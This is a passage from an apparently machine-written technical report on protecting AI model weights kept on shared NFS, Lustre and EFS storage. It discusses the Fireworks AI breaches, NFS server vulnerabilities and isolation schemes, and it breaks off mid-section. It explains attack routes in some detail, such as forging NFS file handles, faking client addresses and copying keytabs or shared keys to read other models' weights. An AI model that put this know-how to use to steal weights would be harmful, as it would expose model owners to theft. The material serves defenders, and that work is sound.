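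The second breach started at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that attackers hit the provider on 23 October and used it the next day to reach those machines and run an unauthorised workload. This exposed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who put the number of files in the tens of thousands.

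It isn't certain which breach exposed the weights. Claims Journal links the incomplete models to the misuse of credentials in early October, while Greig lists the data stolen in the two breaches together, including datasets and "other AI-related data".

The word "incomplete" is also ambiguous. In *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese summary of the company's notice, 杨 (2026) takes it to mean unfinished models. These would probably be checkpoints from customers' training jobs, and a late checkpoint can be almost as good as the final model. The word could also mean that the intruder got only parts of the weights files, which would be worth much less.

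Fireworks has not attributed the loss to a shared filesystem or explained how the intruder obtained its credentials. The weights could have been in an object store, on one machine's disk or on a shared filesystem. 杨 reports that the company responded by tightening access to its storage and analysis systems, temporarily stopping customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves, and moving some training jobs to an environment with extra network and storage protection. These steps suggest that Fireworks thought too many accounts could read stored data, but they would make sense for any kind of storage.

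Two Fireworks customers reported losses involving cloud storage. Uber said an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. Cursor, which makes a code editor, said a key it had issued to Fireworks gave access to a storage bucket of records from its coding agents. This resembles the theft of a cache's S3 key more than root's misuse of a mount. David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all these losses.

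Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is even weaker evidence, because the model-hosting company reported unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials but not to private weights.

### Flaws in the file server itself

File permissions, export rules and root squash depend on the file server working as designed. An attacker who takes over the server can ignore them and read the files from its disks. In early 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini used the company's AI model Claude to find serious flaws in the NFS servers of both FreeBSD and Linux.

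The FreeBSD flaw, CVE-2026-4747, is in the module that adds Kerberos authentication and encryption to NFS. It lets a remote attacker run code in the server's kernel. The FreeBSD Project's *FreeBSD Security Advisory FreeBSD-SA-26:08.rpcsec_gss* (2026) lists every supported version as affected. One passage in the advisory states that the attacker does not have to authenticate first, but another refers to an authenticated user.

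Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, the finder's record of the flaw, describes a test by Carlini on a virtual machine running the standard version of FreeBSD 14.4 with Kerberos for NFS switched on. He logged in to the server as root from another machine, without having an account on the server. He traced the flaw to code written in 2008.

Only servers that have loaded the Kerberos module are vulnerable, so an operator who relies on AUTH_SYS alone is probably safe from this flaw. An operator who adopted Kerberos to make clients prove their identity is exposed until they install the patch. Stronger authentication adds code that can have its own flaws, though this isn't a good reason to avoid Kerberos.

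FreeBSD released a fix within a week of Carlini's report. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated the vulnerability on the day of the advisory. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-4747 (GCVE-0-2026-4747)*, CISA recorded that a proof of concept existed and that a successful attack would give total control, but recorded no real attacks.

The Linux flaw, CVE-2026-31402, affects servers that offer NFS version 4.0. Layton (2026), in *[PATCH] nfsd*, describes it as memory corruption that a remote attacker can cause without authenticating. He believes it dates from before the kernel project adopted the git version-control system in 2005. Red Hat warns in *CVE-2026-31402* that an attacker could use the flaw to crash the server or possibly run code on it, and offers no practical workaround. Red Hat's assessment is inconsistent because it describes the attacker as remote but bases its severity score of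 7.8 out of 10 on a local one.

There is less evidence that an attacker could use the Linux flaw to read files. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M3T0RBQ8 · torvalds/linux*, Carlini reproduced the memory corruption on two recent kernels. Anthropic rates the flaw as high severity but doesn't describe a takeover like the one on FreeBSD.

Carlini reported the Linux flaw on 22 February. Two days later, Layton posted the fix and an explanation of the flaw on a public mailing list. Anthropic lists the patch as released on 15 March, so anyone who followed the list had almost three weeks to study the flaw before its release. Many servers would have stayed vulnerable for longer, because operators had to install the patch.

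All 500 nodes in the example fleet can reach the file server over the network. An attacker who took over the server from any of them would get all ten models, even if the operator had limited each node to its own model. The attacker might not need root on the node if the container could reach the server. The operator should therefore patch the file server at least as quickly as the nodes. This usually means restarting it, but nodes that have already loaded their models could keep answering users, and only new nodes would have to wait.

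Both flaws went unnoticed for more than 15 years before Claude found them within a month of each other. Attackers can use capable models to search the same code, so operators should expect more flaws of this kind. The two reports cover only the NFS servers built into FreeBSD and Linux, not Lustre. An operator who buys a storage appliance may have to ask the vendor which server software the appliance runs.

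### Research computing centres

Many research centres let hundreds of people run their own programs on machines that mount a shared filesystem. Even there, it is hard to find well-documented intrusions in which an attacker used root access on one node to reach other users' files.

Penn State's computing institute, ICDS, reported in *Security Advisory 2026-05-07* (2026) that an exploit for Dirty Frag, a Linux kernel flaw, could affect its cluster. The exploit relied on parts of the kernel that the cluster didn't normally load, and administrators disabled them without restarting any machines or interrupting jobs. The institute reported no intrusion, so the advisory is evidence that such clusters face kernel flaws, but not that anyone has used one to read shared files.

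### What the public record can't show

Public sources can't establish whether anyone has taken an AI company's weights from a share, partly because victims don't have to disclose much. Uber filed notices with state attorneys general after the Fireworks breach because the attacker had read driver's licence data. US state breach-notification laws generally cover personal information, not model weights. A company that lost only weights might tell the affected customers, its investors or the police, but it could often avoid a public notice.

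The notices that do appear usually list the kinds of data involved but not how they were accessed. They can also be wrong at first. Fireworks reported no evidence of access to models in October, then disclosed the incomplete weights a month later. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) describes a similar correction. On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion, a customer that makes workplace software, about a small set of accessed data that turned out to be synthetic test data. The data Fireworks supplied on 8 November included real users' AI chat transcripts. A company's early statement that it has found no evidence of stolen weights is therefore weak reassurance.

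Some victims may never learn that their files were copied, because copying leaves the original in place and a read under a valid identity can look like normal work. Uber's alerts never went off while the attacker was reading its data with Fireworks' credentials. An intruder who takes a serving account's UID on an NFS share would be just as hard to notice.

The lack of known cases could also mean that such thefts are rare. Fireworks linked its intruders to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models. Greig cites Google researchers who saw this kind of attack run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. Criminals have little reason to copy terabytes of weights and find their own GPUs when they can sell access to a model that the victim runs and pays for. A rival developer or a government would have more reason to want the weights and be less likely to reveal that it had them.

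The published cases also depend on which systems researchers can test. SAP AI Core was the third AI service that Wiz studied, after Hugging Face and Replicate, and all three let customers run their own models or code. Outsiders can't submit jobs to a fleet that serves only its owner's models, so researchers can't test its file shares in this way without the owner's cooperation.

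## Restricting each client to part of the filesystem

An intruder with root on a node can claim any UID, but this doesn't give access to files that the server doesn't make available to that machine. The operator can therefore divide the share by machine, so that a node serving model A can reach only model A's directory. This works only if the server can identify each client and keep it inside its directory.

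### One NFS export per model

On an NFS server, the operator replaces the single export of `/models` with ten exports, each for the nodes that serve one model:

`/models/model-a @model-a-nodes(ro)`

`/models/model-b @model-b-nodes(ro)`

Each name after the @ sign is a netgroup, a named list of hosts. Suppose gpu-node-17 serves model A, and root on that node asks to mount `/models/model-b`. The server refuses because the node isn't on model B's list, whatever UID the request contains. The operator also has to delete the old line for `/models`, because it would still let every node mount all ten directories.

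Exporting all of `/models` and relying on permissions to protect the directories inside it is weaker than exporting those directories separately, even if the server squashes every user. Tenable's *CVE-2025-12801* describes a flaw in the Linux mount service that gave an NFSv3 client access to any subdirectory of an exported directory, regardless of file permissions and squash settings. The service was checking the path with its own root privileges. *Fix access checks when mounting subdirectories in NFSv3* (Myklebust, 2026) made it check as the requesting user, after any squashing. An option restores the old behaviour for sites that depend on it, but Myklebust points out that an administrator can always add a separate export for a subdirectory instead.

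### How a client can leave an exported directory

Separate exports don't necessarily keep a client inside its directory. HvS-Consulting found that with common Linux defaults, a client that can mount an exported subdirectory can also reach other files on the same filesystem. The firm used this weakness to read Debian's password hashes.

The attack relies on file handles. A Linux handle identifies a file by its inode number, which the filesystem uses in place of a name. By default, the server checks that the file is on the exported filesystem but not that it is inside the exported directory. An intruder can therefore mount model A's directory, take a valid handle and change the inode number to that of the filesystem's top directory. On ext4, a common Linux filesystem, that number is always 2. The intruder can then look up model B by name and read it using a UID that has permission.

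HvS-Consulting lists these preconditions:

- The server runs Linux.
- The `subtree_check` option is off, which is the default.
- The top directory of the filesystem has a predictable inode number, as on many common filesystems.
- The export is a subdirectory and not the top of the filesystem.
- The attacker can mount the export.

The example fleet would meet all of them if its ten model directories were on one ext4 filesystem. The firm's tools also work on XFS and Btrfs. On Btrfs, they can reach every subvolume and snapshot, so giving each model its own subvolume doesn't isolate it. On ZFS, an attacker can reach only the dataset that contains the export, and the firm left ZFS out of its tools because it considered the attack too impractical there.

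The most dependable fix is to give each model its own filesystem and export its top directory. A forged file handle can then reach only that model's files. The firm says a client might still reach other filesystems on the server if root squash is off and the attacker can make the NFS server restart.

Separate filesystems are necessary if the models share a Linux server with default settings, but two options can keep clients inside their exported directory on a single filesystem. Turning on `subtree_check` makes the server verify that each file is inside that directory. This can cause errors when someone renames a file that a client has open, so it is off by default, but operators rarely rename weights. The Linux `exports` manual suggests the option for filesystems that are mostly read-only.

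The newer option is to sign the handles. *kNFSD Signed Filehandles* (Coddington, 2026) proposed that the server use a secret key to compute a short code for each handle and attach it. If a client changes the handle, the code no longer matches and the server rejects the handle. Coddington puts the chance of guessing a valid code at 1 in 2^64. Linus Torvalds has merged the feature into Linux, but the administrator has to supply a key and turn on `sign_fh` for each export. The matching administration tools were still under review in March 2026 (Dickson, 2026, *nfs-utils*), so many installed servers probably lack them.

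### Setting up groups in Lustre

Lustre can do the same with nodemaps, which are policy groups for clients. Each nodemap can have a fileset, a subdirectory that its clients mount instead of the whole tree. The Lustre Collective sets this up for several tenants on Lustre 2.17. In an inference fleet, a tenant could be the group of nodes that serves one model.

1. The administrator creates a privileged group, `lustre_servers`, for the addresses on the storage network. Its `admin` setting lets root remain root, and its `trusted` setting leaves UIDs unchanged. Only this group can reach the whole filesystem, and it must include every Lustre server.
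2. The administrator turns off both settings for the default group, which catches any client that belongs to no other group, and sets `deny_mount` so that these clients can't mount anything.
3. The administrator activates nodemaps for the whole filesystem.
4. For each tenant, the administrator creates a group with its own range of client addresses, such as `10.100.101.[0-255]@tcp101`. Ranges in different groups can't overlap.
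5. The administrator sets the group's fileset, such as `/tenants/tenant1`.
6. The administrator gives the group an ID offset, which moves its UIDs and GIDs into a range that no other tenant uses.

On a running fleet, the tenant groups should exist before the administrator activates nodemaps. Otherwise, new inference nodes would fall into the default group and couldn't load their models.

The fileset is easy to forget because the Lustre Collective's slides list it in the summary of each tenant's settings but omit it from the sample commands. According to Vef, a group without a fileset has no subdirectory restriction, so its clients could mount all ten models.

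A client's mount command doesn't need to name its fileset. Ihara (2023) demonstrated this in *Secure Namespace Isolation in Lustre* by running the same mount command on clients of two tenants. Each client showed only its own tenant's files. `deny_mount` didn't exist yet, so he pointed the default group at an empty fileset called `/null`. A similar configuration was already in production use.

Since version 2.17, a group can have one primary fileset and up to 255 alternates, and the administrator can make any of them read-only. This suits base models that several teams share, as they do at NetEase. Model A's group could have `/models/model-a` as its primary fileset, a shared base model as an alternate, and no access to anything else.

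These restrictions don't slow down reading. The Sanger Institute, a British genomics research centre, found no significant difference between ordinary access and access through a nodemap on the same machine.

### Working one UID through an offset

Suppose model A's group has an offset of 100,000 and a limit of 100,000. The server adds 100,000 to every UID from 0 to 99,999 that the group's clients send. Model A's process runs as UID 2001 on the node, so the server treats it as UID 102001. Model B's group has an offset of 200,000, so its UID 2002 becomes 202002 on the server.

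| Sent from | UID in the request | UID on the server | Can it act as model B's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B's node | 2002 | 202002 | Yes |
| Model A's node | 2001 | 102001 | No |
| Model A's node | 2002 | 102002 | No |
| Model A's node | 102002 | None, outside the range | No |

In the last row, an intruder tries 102002, hoping the server will add 100,000 and get 202002. That number is above the limit, so the server doesn't translate it. The server refuses the request if `deny_unknown` is on and otherwise substitutes an unprivileged user.

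Existing weights need new owners on the server before this works. Model B's files should belong to UID 202002 and a GID in the same range, with mode 640. If they have mode 644, any UID can read them despite the offset.

Before offsets were available, administrators had to list each ID translation separately. *NCSA Lustre Site Update* (Maloney, 2025) reports about 9,000 UIDs and 600 GIDs in one such mapping at NCSA, a US supercomputing centre. An automated process added new users every 30 minutes, but staff were still working out how to remove people who had left.

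If the fileset already hides model B, the offset is a second barrier in case a client gets around the fileset. Lustre identifies each file by a number called a FID, and some operations use that number instead of a path. Buisson (2023), in *lustre*, describes a patch that stopped one such operation, file deletion, from reaching outside the client's fileset. But the patch put the check in the client's own code, where root on the client could remove it. Administrators can block a group from using these operations by withholding the `byfid_ops` permission.

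A client might also get around its fileset through Lustre's storage servers, because the metadata server checks permissions and the storage servers only send the data. Buisson's *In The Works* lists an improvement that labels stored data with its owner, so that Lustre can check the owner against a group's ID mapping. No one seems to have published a test of whether a modified Lustre client can read weights outside its fileset, so an operator should also use offsets and mode 640.

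### Whether the server can trust a client's address

Lustre developer Buisson wrote in 2024 that a fileset guarantees isolation "as long as clients NIDs can be trusted". In 2025 slides, Buisson wrote that the NIDs can be trusted if users don't have root on the clients or if the clients prove their identity cryptographically.

The first of those grounds no longer holds if an intruder has root on a node. Traill (2022), who built a system of this kind at NVIDIA, warns in *Cambridge-1* that someone who compromises a client's root account can trivially fake its NID. An intruder with root on a model A node could take the address of a model B node, perhaps one that is switched off, and the server would offer them model B. NFS exports have the same weakness because they also identify machines by address.

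The network can prevent this if it checks addresses somewhere the node can't control. DDN's *Isolation Explained* suggests separating clients from servers with Lustre routers that users can't access, and giving each tenant its own network. If a client changes its NID, the router doesn't forward its traffic.

The Sanger Institute uses ordinary network switches for the same purpose. Its users have root on their virtual machines and can take any UID, so it gives each project a separate virtual network for Lustre traffic. Rules on the switches let each network reach only the Lustre addresses meant for its division. If Lustre matched an address to the wrong project, the exposed data would at least belong to the same division.

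In the example fleet, the operator could create ten virtual networks, one for each model. An intruder could still impersonate other nodes on the same network, but those nodes can read only the model the intruder already has. The nodes must not be able to reach the switches' management system, or the intruder could change the rules. Alternatively, the operator could give each group a secret key, which makes the address less important but leaves a key on every node.

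### What limits the number of groups

The Lustre Collective lists five remaining problems in its 2026 presentation:

- A client can belong to only one tenant.
- Lustre lacks strong authentication of tenants.
- It can't limit how much of the system's speed one tenant uses.
- Tenants can't use project IDs, which Lustre uses for storage quotas.
- Without encryption, tenants' data lacks strong privacy.

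The rule of one tenant per client matters most when a node serves several small models. A node that serves models A and B needs a group that can read both, and a node that serves A and C needs another. With ten models, a scheduler that could combine any two would need up to 55 groups, 45 for the pairs and 10 for the single models.

The number of groups used to be strictly limited. Uppsala University's computing centre needed to isolate up to 200 tenants (Buisson, 2018). In 2021, however, the Sanger Institute reported that its supplier supported only 32 nodemaps per filesystem. Sanger used one nodemap for each project and had just under 200 projects, so a single filesystem couldn't have served most of them.

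No maximum seems to have been published for current versions. *Lustre 2.18 and Beyond* (Dilger, 2026) describes support for thousands of additional server addresses, which Lustre needs if each tenant has its own network, so the developers clearly expect many tenants. Ten groups would have fitted even within the old limit. An operator who wants hundreds should ask the supplier how many are supported and test how long mounting takes.

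### A separate filesystem for each tenant

The operator could instead give each model a whole filesystem with its own servers and disks. The Lustre Collective says this is typical of large public clouds and strongly isolates both data and performance. A mistake in a fileset or a flaw in its checks then can't expose another tenant's files, because those files are on a different filesystem. However, this approach needs much more infrastructure and makes it harder to shrink a tenant's storage.

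IBM makes the same comparison for its cluster filesystem, Storage Scale, and recommends separate filesystems where tenants need strict security, and subdirectories where there are many tenants or their storage needs change often. IBM says the control that limits a remote cluster to certain subdirectories "does not offer a hard security boundary", so the storage administrator must fully trust whoever has root on the remote cluster. This warning is more direct than the one Lustre's developers give about filesets. The subdirectory control supports at most 31 tenant clusters per filesystem, while one storage cluster can have up to 256 filesystems.

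Separate filesystems avoid some of their usual drawbacks when they hold model weights, because the operator knows the size of each model in advance and the files don't grow. But a filesystem's speed depends on how many disks and servers it has. If the operator divides one large system into ten equal parts, fifty nodes loading the same model can use only a tenth of the original bandwidth. On a shared system, they could use nearly all of it when the other groups of nodes were idle.

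Separate filesystems also need restrictions on the network or on clients. If a model A node can reach model B's servers and they accept its mount request, root on the node can still read model B. Traill kept a single filesystem for Cambridge-1 partly because separate ones would have required more network automation and possibly more storage equipment.

Filesets with offsets and separate networks are a reasonable choice for ten models that belong to one company. Separate filesystems are justified for a few models that are much more valuable than the rest, or for customers who don't trust each other. On a plain Linux NFS server, a separate filesystem is only another volume on the same machine, so it makes sense to give each model its own.

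### The example fleet in ten groups

With ten groups of fifty nodes, the yearly chance that an intruder reaches a given model falls from the 39% calculated earlier to about 5%. This also assumes that the network stops nodes from taking each other's addresses and that nobody takes over the file server.

The average number of models exposed in a year falls from about four to about 0.5, but the chance that at least one is exposed stays at 39%.

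Much of the benefit disappears if the groups overlap. The table shows the effect of letting every node read several models, with access spread evenly.

| Models each node can read | Nodes that can read a given model | Yearly chance that the model is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 4.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 250 | 22% |
| 10 | 500 | 39% |

The operator should also count machines other than the serving nodes. If 20 administrative machines can mount the whole tree, 70 machines can read each model and the chance rises to 6.8%, assuming the administrative machines are as safe as the others. They may be more exposed, because people log in to them.

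### What happens when nodes change models

The example operator wants a node to be able to serve model A at noon and model B in the evening. With separate groups, the scheduler has to stop the old model, change the node's group, mount the new directory and load the new weights. If each group has its own virtual network, the scheduler also has to move the node to another network. The rules that make a node's address trustworthy therefore make the node harder to reassign.

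Cambridge-1 had this problem with 80 GPU machines that moved between tenants. Traill reports that adding a node to a group took about 2.6 seconds, and that Lustre didn't guarantee the order of rapid changes. If someone added a node, removed it and quickly added it again, it might not end up in the group. His team gave each node its own queue and waited for each change to take effect before making the next.

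The Sanger Institute had a related problem. When it applied all of a group's settings at once, some of the filesystem's servers didn't receive them consistently. Its script now sets the address range and basic restrictions first, then waits until they appear on the other metadata servers before setting the fileset and ID mapping.

Vef puts the normal delay for a change at tens of seconds. That hardly matters for a model that takes five minutes to load, but it could double the start-up time of NetEase's fastest services. The number of changes matters too. If 100 nodes switch models every evening and switch back every morning, the operator makes 200 moves a day, each requiring one removal and one addition.

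Lustre's ordinary client groups, called nodemaps, weren't designed to change often. *Lustre Dynamic Nodemap* (Buisson, 2024) reports that the servers record each change in a configuration log, so frequent changes use up space and slow down mounting. Lustre 2.17 added dynamic nodemaps, which exist only in the servers' memory and take effect immediately. The operator's own software has to create them on every server and keep them consistent.

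Dynamic groups disappear when a server restarts, and their clients then fall back to a permanent parent group. A dynamic group can only narrow its parent's filesets, so if ten groups each cover one model, their parent has to cover all ten. After a restart, a node could mount every model until the operator's software recreated its group. Buisson raised the idea of refusing mounts under the parent alone, and an operator should test whether this works before relying on dynamic groups.

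Removing a node from a group may not end its access either. DDN notes that clients have to remount before a new definition applies to them, and an intruder with root could leave the old mount in place. The operator should restart the node from outside, or use Lustre's newer ability to ban a client. NFS has an advantage because a Linux server checks the machine on each request. Once the server has reloaded its list of hosts, it stops answering the removed node, even if the node keeps the share mounted.

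Even perfect removal doesn't stop an intruder who stays on the node from copying each model as it arrives. If every node serves three models in turn and the intruder remains through all three, each model's yearly chance of being copied rises to about 14%. Reinstalling the node from a trusted image before each move would usually remove the intruder, but it would make the switch several minutes longer. Because the scheduler can now give any node access to any model, whoever controls the scheduler can read them all.

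An operator who finds this too slow or too complicated will be tempted to widen the groups. A compromise is to keep most nodes in fixed groups and let a small reserve read every model. With 40 fixed nodes for each model and 100 reserve nodes, the chance that a given model is exposed is about 13%, and the chance of losing all ten models through a single reserve node is 9.5%. Halving the reserve to 50 nodes, with 45 fixed nodes for each model, lowers these figures to 9.1% and 4.9%. The reserve should be only as large as normal swings in demand require, and its nodes need the strictest protection because each one can read every model.

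## Making clients prove who they are

An intruder with root on a node can fake the address and UID the node presents, so a server that relies on either can let in the wrong machine. Authentication requires the client to hold a secret, such as a key or a ticket. An intruder without model B's secret can't pose as one of model B's nodes or accounts. But a node needs some secret to load its own model, and root can use every secret on the node, so the protection depends on how much each secret gives access to.

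| Scheme | What the server verifies | Secret on the node | What root on the node can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerberos | The machine and the user | The machine's key and users' tickets | Whatever those users can read |
| NFS over TLS with client certificates | The machine | The certificate's private key | Everything the server offers that machine, under any UID |
| Amazon EFS with IAM and access points | The cloud account | Temporary cloud credentials | The directories that account may mount |
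| Lustre shared key | Membership of a group of machines | The group's key | Everything the server offers that group |
| GSSIAM for Lustre | The cloud account | A token and the means to get more | Files labelled for the tokens the node can get |

### Kerberos on NFS

Kerberos relies on a central server, the key distribution centre (KDC), which holds a secret key for every user, machine and service. Users log in once and the rest of the network then trusts that login, as SUSE's *Network authentication with Kerberos* explains. When model A's process opens a file on an NFS share, the exchange runs roughly as follows:

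1. The process's account proves its identity to the KDC, which issues a ticket.
2. The node uses that ticket to get another for the file server. The new ticket names the account, and the KDC encrypts it with the file server's key so that the node can't alter it.
3. The file server decrypts the ticket and looks up the account's UID and groups in its own records.
4. The node and the server now share a temporary key, which the node uses to compute a checksum for each request.

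An intruder with root on gpu-node-17 can still switch to UID 2002, but the node has no ticket for model B's account, so the server refuses the read. This protection fails if the export also accepts AUTH_SYS, because the intruder can use that instead. It also fails if model B's weights have mode 644, because model A's account can then read them.

NFS supports Kerberos at three levels. `krb5` authenticates the user, `krb5i` also protects the data against changes on the network, and `krb5p` encrypts it. The higher levels don't restrict root on a client, because the client has to decrypt the data to use it.

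Root can act as any user whose ticket is on the node. If someone uses the benchmarking account on an inference node, an intruder with root there can use its ticket to read all ten models. Kerberos still makes root squash more useful, because root can no longer get around it by taking the UID of a user who has never logged in there.

### Kerberos on Lustre and NVIDIA's deployment

Lustre can use Kerberos too. *Cross-Realm Lustre Kerberos on Large GPU clusters* (Degremont, 2023) presents it as NVIDIA's solution to a default that lets anyone who becomes root on a client access all data. *Lustre Kerberos Update* (Buisson, 2023) adds that without authentication, a machine on the network can even join as a storage server if it has the names of the management server and the filesystem. With Kerberos, every client and server needs its own key, stored in a file called a keytab, and users need tickets.

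Lustre used to look for each user's ticket in a file whose name anyone could guess from the UID. This conflicted with NVIDIA's security policy, so the developers made Lustre follow the system's setting for where to keep tickets, which can be the kernel instead of a file. Tickets in the kernel are harder for other users to find, but root can still switch to a user's UID and use the ticket.

Degremont and Dauchy (2024) report in *IO for Large Language Models and secured AI workflows* that the metadata server checks users' Kerberos tickets, but the storage servers don't authenticate users. Even with Kerberos, a modified client might therefore still be able to request a file's contents directly from a storage server.

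Degremont and Dauchy describe a cluster that NVIDIA built as a slightly smaller version of Eos, its supercomputer of 576 eight-GPU machines. The cluster's Lustre filesystem, with a peak speed of about 1 TB/s, uses both Kerberos and subdirectory mounts. Users need a Kerberos ticket to log in to the cluster and to read files. The cluster is used to train and test models. There seems to be no comparable published account of a fleet that serves them.

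NVIDIA had to fix several problems. When it moved to FreeIPA, a package for managing accounts, the tickets became so large that they crashed Lustre. Tickets could reach 64 KiB, but Lustre's client code allowed for only 1 KiB. NVIDIA also had to extend the minimum recovery time after a server failure to 500 seconds, because clients made extra connection attempts.

Buisson says that before an earlier revival in Lustre 2.8, the Kerberos code barely compiled and crashed when turned on. Few sites used it afterwards, so bugs remained. The developers now test it regularly, and *Lustre 2.17 and Beyond* (Dilger, 2025) lists further fixes from NVIDIA. An operator should still test failover and large tickets before depending on it.

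### Why tickets are awkward for inference services

Kerberos suits people who type a password at the start of a workday. An inference service may crash overnight and have to reload its model with nobody there to type one. Kerberos tickets also expire, typically within a day, so a service that runs for weeks can't rely on one login.

Operators usually put the service account's key in a keytab on the node so that the software can get new tickets by itself. An intruder with root can copy that keytab and keep getting tickets until the operator changes the key. If model A's nodes hold only model A's keytab, the intruder gains little beyond the model already on the node. But Kerberos makes almost no difference if the whole fleet uses one serving account, because that account's keytab gives access to all ten models.

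Each new node also needs its own key. Myklebust and Lever's *Towards Remote Procedure Call Encryption by Default* lists the burden of supplying keys to every client, including short-lived ones, as one reason AUTH_SYS remains common. An operator who starts 100 nodes during a traffic spike has to create and deliver 100 machine keys without sending any to an impostor.

NVIDIA faced a similar problem with continuous integration, the automated jobs that test its software. Such jobs often run under shared accounts, which make it hard to trace who did what and encourage people to leave files open to everyone. NVIDIA instead uses Sybil, an open-source program that fetches a ticket for the user whose job is about to run, so the job can run unattended under that person's identity.

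An inference operator could do the same with one account per model. vLLM reads the weights only at startup, so the scheduler could supply a ticket that lasts just long enough to load them. An intruder who arrived later would find an expired ticket. An intruder already on the node could use the ticket during the load, but only to read the model the node was loading.

This moves the risk to the service that issues the tickets. An intruder could get model B's ticket if the service accepted a false claim that gpu-node-17 was about to serve model B. The service has to check each request against the scheduler's record. It also needs stronger protection than the nodes because it can act as any account.

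### NFS over TLS

TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, can also protect NFS. The client first sends an empty request to check whether the server supports TLS. If it does, they set up an encrypted connection, and the client sends ordinary NFS requests through it. Myklebust and Lever describe two ways to do this. In one, only the server presents a certificate, so the traffic is private but the client remains anonymous. In the other, the client also presents a certificate, so the server can reject a machine it doesn't recognise.

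Client certificates solve the problem of faked addresses. The server identifies a certificate by its serial number and issuer, since a client's name and IP address may change. An intruder on a model A node who takes a model B node's address still lacks that node's private key.

But TLS doesn't verify the UID in the request. The server can't tell whether a certificate represents one user or everyone on the machine, so the standard rules out using the certificate to authenticate users. Root on gpu-node-17 can send UID 2002 through an authenticated connection, and the server will return model B if it offers that machine all of `/models`. Encryption then hides the theft from anyone monitoring the network.

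TLS therefore works best with separate exports for each model. The operator should check that the server can link a certificate to a specific export. If the server only checks that the certificate is valid and then chooses the export by address, a model A node could still mount model B by using a model B node's address.

The private key also needs protection on the node, because Myklebust and Lever warn that privileged users there may be able to access it. An intruder who copied the key could connect from another machine that can reach the server, so the operator should be able to revoke one node's certificate quickly. The standard advises servers to recheck existing connections when an issuer revokes a certificate, and to close those that are no longer trustworthy.

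An operator has to require TLS on both the client and the server. The opening request is unencrypted, so an attacker on the network can alter the exchange to make TLS appear unavailable, and a client that accepts this will continue without encryption. The standard covers only TCP and UDP connections. Some GPU clusters run NFS over RDMA, which moves data between machines' memory with little work for the processors, and these clusters would need a different form of protection.

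### Amazon EFS as a cloud version

Amazon EFS can check a client's cloud account before letting the client mount the filesystem. The customer writes a policy that names the IAM roles allowed to use it. A role is an identity that a machine can take on, and Amazon gives the node temporary credentials for it. Amazon's mount program uses these credentials to prove the role over an encrypted connection. The anonymous NFS tools that Wiz used against SAP would fail under such a policy.

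An EFS access point also restricts a client to one directory, which the client sees as the top of the filesystem. It can replace the UID and groups in every request with fixed ones. In the example fleet, access point A could expose `/models/model-a` and set the UID to 2001, and the policy could allow the role for model A's nodes to mount only through it. If root on one of those nodes sent UID 2002, EFS would replace it with 2001.

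The access point doesn't authenticate anyone on its own. If the policy lets any client connect, an intruder can choose a different access point or mount the whole filesystem without one. The policy has to require both the right role and the right access point.

An intruder with root on a node can request the role's credentials just as the mount program does, and can use a copy of them until they expire. If each model has a separate role, those credentials open only one directory. If all 500 nodes share a role so that any node can serve any model, the intruder can mount all ten access points one after another.

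### Lustre shared keys

Lustre's simpler alternative to Kerberos is a shared secret key for each group of clients. It needs no central server and no keys for users. Lustre Wiki's *Shared Secret Key Authentication And Encryption* lists it as available since version 2.9. The administrator loads the key for model A's group on the servers and on the fifty nodes that serve model A. When one of those nodes mounts Lustre, it has to show that it holds the key:

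1. The node reads the name of its group from the key file and sends a hash of it, a fixed-length code computed from the name.
2. The server looks up the node's network address to find which group it belongs to.
3. The server takes that group's key and verifies an HMAC, a checksum that only a holder of the key can compute. The checksum also covers the hash of the group's name.
4. If the checksum matches, the server accepts the node and applies the group's restrictions.

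A node needs both the right address and the right key to connect. If an intruder on a model A node uses a model B address, the server checks for model B's key and the connection fails. Cambridge-1 used one such key per tenant.

The key authenticates machines, not users. Root on an accepted node can still claim any UID within the group's range and read everything in the group's fileset. Root can also copy the key, which is the same on all fifty nodes, so if one node is compromised, the operator has to replace the key on all of them. In a sample key that Buisson shows, a session expires after one week (604,800 seconds). An operator who withdraws a key should therefore also disconnect the clients and confirm that they can't return.

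### Identifying a tenant by its key

In 2025, Buisson proposed using a client's key to determine its group. The server would use the hash of the group's name to choose the key, then verify the checksum. A client could falsely send the hash for model B, but it couldn't compute a valid checksum without model B's key. The table shows what an intruder who has copied model A's key could do under each method.

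| What the intruder tries with model A's key | Server finds the group by address | Server finds the group by key |
|---|---|---|
| Use the address of a model B node | Refused | Gets model A |
| Claim to belong to model B's group | Refused | Refused |
| Connect from an address outside every group | Refused | Gets model A |

The new method makes it easier to move nodes between models. The scheduler installs the new model's key on the node and remounts the filesystem, without changing the group's address list. Traill had wanted this for Cambridge-1 because it would have made the update queues unnecessary.

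The drawback is that a stolen key works from any machine that can reach the servers. Buisson keeps the ability to ban particular addresses, but someone with root on a machine can often change its address. Deleting the key from a node doesn't reliably end its access either, because an intruder may have kept a copy. The operator can be sure that access has ended only after replacing the key for the whole group. Operators therefore still need network rules that stop outside machines from reaching Lustre.

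Keys are more useful when containers for several tenants share a node, which Lustre currently treats as a single client. The Lustre Collective expects key-based identification to allow several tenant mounts on one client, each with its own key. A node serving models A and B would hold two keys, and the file server would restrict each mount separately. Ten keys could then cover ten models, which could need 55 groups today if each node serves up to two of them.

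Someone with root on that node could use both keys and read both models, but not the other eight. The arrangement therefore limits an intruder on the host to that host's tenants, but it doesn't protect those tenants from each other once a container's user gains root there.

Buisson also plans to let administrators paste a key as text into a file called `.lgss`, which the mount program would read automatically. This is convenient for short-lived nodes, but people can easily leave the key in a script or container image, and anyone who obtains either can use it.

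Buisson's 2025 proposal was unfinished and didn't yet support Kerberos. In 2026, the Lustre Collective listed the feature among improvements for version 2.18 or later. OpenSFS's *Community Release Update* (2026) gave the fourth quarter as the target for 2.18, so an operator should check that the installed version includes the feature.

### What authentication costs in speed

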